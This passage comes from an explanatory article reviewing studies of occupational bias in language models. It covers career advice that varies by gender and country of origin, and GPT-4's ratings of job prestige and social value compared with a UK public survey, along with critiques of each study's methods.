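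Fuentes and Mueller also measured the models' internal activity. They took the average difference between a model's activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and on sentences from beginners, then measured how far each prompt moved the activity in that direction. This measure varied with race and other traits even where the answers looked alike. In one model, low-income, Black and Hispanic users unexpectedly scored high. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences in reading level. The experiment concerns the person asking, not the people in a story, and its models date from 2024, but it shows that income can affect a model's answers when gender hardly does.

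The choice of people in a simulation can affect its conclusion. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas' opinions became less representative as models wrote more of the personas' details. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, a set of such personas predicted a Democratic sweep. The study doesn't isolate the effect of occupation, which is only one of those details, but a simulated public without manual workers is a poor basis for predicting how a real public would vote or react to a crisis.

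### Jobs suggested to a friend from abroad

A model can also choose an occupation for a real person when it gives career advice. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advice depends on gender and country of origin. In their prompts, a user asks what jobs a friend should look for. The friend has just been laid off and will have to return to a named country unless they find new work. The prompts don't include the friend's education or experience.

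The researchers varied the country (25 in each setting) and the pronoun. The English prompts used "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe", and the Spanish and German prompts used masculine, feminine and non-binary equivalents. They ran each of three wordings 50 times for every combination of country and pronoun, which gives 15,000 prompts per model, language and host country, and 300,000 in total. Five models from the Llama family answered in English, and two of them also answered in Spanish and German.

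Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues grouped the answers using 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead of ISCO-08. A language model sorted the job titles into these categories after seeing eight examples. People who sorted 250 of the titles by hand chose the same category as the model 87.6% of the time.

The US categories cover the answers well but mostly group jobs by field, so they measure status only roughly. For example, chefs, cooks, waiters and kitchen helpers all belong to food preparation and serving. ISCO-08 places chefs at Skill Level 3, cooks and waiters at Level 2, and kitchen helpers at Level 1. With ISCO-08 codes, the researchers could have reported the share of jobs at each skill level suggested to each group.

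The reference was an equal distribution across genders and countries, which suits advice better than the distribution in the real workforce. One of the two measures, the L2 norm, is the straight-line distance from equality. Suppose that 40% of the suggestions in a category go to friends described as "she" and 20% to friends described with each of the other three pronouns. Equality would be 25% each, so the differences are 15, −5, −5 and −5 points, and the distance is √(225 + 25 + 25 + 25), or about 17 points. The score would be the same if the extra suggestions went to "he", because it measures the size of the skew and not its direction.

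All five models showed some gender bias. The clearest examples come from Latxa, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Basque text. For friends from Canada, it tended to suggest project management and computing to men, and caregiving and cleaning to women. Latxa and Llama 3 often gave low-status jobs to women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs to men from Western countries. In some cases, these combined skews persisted even when the results looked fairly balanced by gender or country alone. The researchers described the jobs as "low-status" but did not give each one a prestige score or skill level.

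Llama 3's instruction-tuned version, which has extra training in following requests, came closest to equality, and the researchers conclude that such training reduces bias. Part of the improvement may come from its larger number of answers. In English, the tuned version suggested 281,124 jobs and the untuned version only 7,837, from the same number of prompts. With four pronouns, 25 countries and 22 categories, the average is about 128 jobs per combination for the tuned version and fewer than four for the untuned one. With so few, chance alone produces large departures from equality. It would be fairer to compare the untuned version's jobs with a random 7,837 from the tuned version. Chance is a less likely explanation when particular groups consistently get low-status jobs, but the size of the gap between the two versions is uncertain.

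### How highly GPT-4 rates occupations

A model that rarely writes about lifeguards or cleaners might still rate them as the public does. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), an ILO working paper, compares GPT-4's ratings of occupations with those of people in the United Kingdom. It makes unusually full use of ISCO-08, as its 576 occupations include at least one for each of the 436 unit groups. The researchers also added "unemployed", "retiree", "student" and "homemaker" for comparison, which brought the list to 580 titles.

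In March 2022, 1,219 people rated the prestige of these titles from 0 to 100, and another 1,210 rated their value to society. Each person saw about 245 titles. The researchers deliberately left both terms undefined. They then told GPT-4 to answer as an average UK resident and collected 50 ratings of each title.

GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the public's at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value, so it ranked the occupations in much the same order. Cardiologists, judges and general practitioners were in both top fives for prestige. GPT-4 may have learned part of this order from published prestige scales, some of which are decades old. That explanation works less well for social value, because the correlation is nearly as high even though researchers have studied social value much less.

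The list also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because it ranges from cardiologists to human traffickers. The range is narrower within a single major group. For clerical support workers, the correlation was only 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value, and for machine operators it was 0.75 for social value. For professionals, it was at least 0.90 on both.

GPT-4 also gave higher scores on average than the survey respondents, with 54.1 against 45.9 for prestige and 63.5 against 48.9 for social value. To compare individual titles despite this difference, Gmyrek and colleagues converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average of its own set. On this scale, GPT-4's scores differed from the public's by more than half a standard deviation for 110 titles on prestige and 132 on social value, roughly a fifth of the list in each case.

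The table gives the original scores for some of the titles.

| Title | Prestige, public | Prestige, GPT-4 | Social value, public | Social value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 82.0 | 87.8 | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| Charity collector | 31.8 | 57.8 | 44.5 | 78.2 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | 33.2 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 60.5 |
| Lifeguard | 57.3 | 45.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Online scammer | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

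GPT-4 over-rated prestige most for data miner and charity collector. It over-rated social value most for email marketer, chatbot conversation trainer, data miner, online video content creator, tattooist, charity collector and chatbot operator. Five of those seven are new digital jobs. The survey rated specific titles, whereas an average for each unit group could have hidden these errors, because such jobs often share a group with older ones. The public's unfamiliarity with the jobs is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers had tested the titles beforehand and replaced any that fewer than 80% of people understood.

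The occupations whose prestige GPT-4 under-rated most included village head, organised crime boss, ship's captain, assassin and lifeguard. Those whose social value it under-rated most included smuggler, witch doctor, firefighter, rickshaw driver and the unemployed. Gmyrek and colleagues describe many of these as stigmatised or unusual in Britain. GPT-4's written reasons for the lifeguard's prestige score included the lack of advanced degrees and the young, seasonal workforce, which suggests it gave formal qualifications more weight than the public did.

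Some of the under-rating comes from the conversion. GPT-4 gave lifeguards almost the same social value as the public did, 70.0 against 69.2, but they count as under-rated because GPT-4 rated most other occupations much higher than the public did. For the illegal jobs, some of the difference comes from the bottom of the scale. GPT-4 gave almost all of them exactly zero for prestige every time, while an average over hundreds of people will be above zero if even a few of them move the slider. The public also put these jobs at the bottom. A large difference for an organised crime boss is more interesting, because it means that people give the role some prestige that GPT-4 doesn't.

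GPT-4's ratings most closely matched those of White men and women aged 25 and over. They matched least well with those of non-White men of all ages and non-White women aged 55 and over. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a non-White man of 55 or over barely improved the match with that group. These results may reflect whose opinions are common in the training text. Small samples are another possible reason. Only about 280 of the people who rated prestige were non-White, and the researchers divided them into six groups by age and gender. Averages from so few people are noisy, which lowers the match even for good predictions.

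GPT-4's 50 ratings of a job title also varied much less than people's did, and often consisted of a few repeated values. A researcher could use them to guess the average rating people give a plumber, but not how much people disagree.

### Newer models

The prestige ratings come from the 2023 version of GPT-4, now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of 580 titles on a newer model. Two smaller studies overlap with that comparison. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, De Vries, Hill and Ruis built four prestige scales from model ratings and concluded that they were valid when checked against human scales, with some important limitations. *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?* reports GPT-4o's ratings of common occupations and its explanations for them. The explanations included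 pay, education, social value and authority, which sociologists have long studied, and fame, which they have largely overlooked. These explanations are useful as hypotheses, but they don't establish what produced the ratings, because a model can give a sensible reason for a number it reached in some other way.

More recently, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave AI a prominent place in their advice and raised their salary estimates for AI jobs. This resembles GPT-4's generous prestige ratings for chatbot trainers, though salary is a different measure from prestige, and researchers can check the estimates against actual pay.

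Models may also be more generally prone to giving generous scores in the right order. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) cites a study by Lyu and Thompson from the same year in which models that judged occupational questions preserved the human order but differed from people on the absolute amounts. Unless a particular model's scores have been shown to match the public's, it is safer to use them to rank occupations than to assume that the public would also give a 60 where the model does.

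A repeat of the prestige study would need new human ratings as well as a new model. The UK survey, which gave chatbot trainers a prestige score of 33, took place eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and the British public may now rate them differently.
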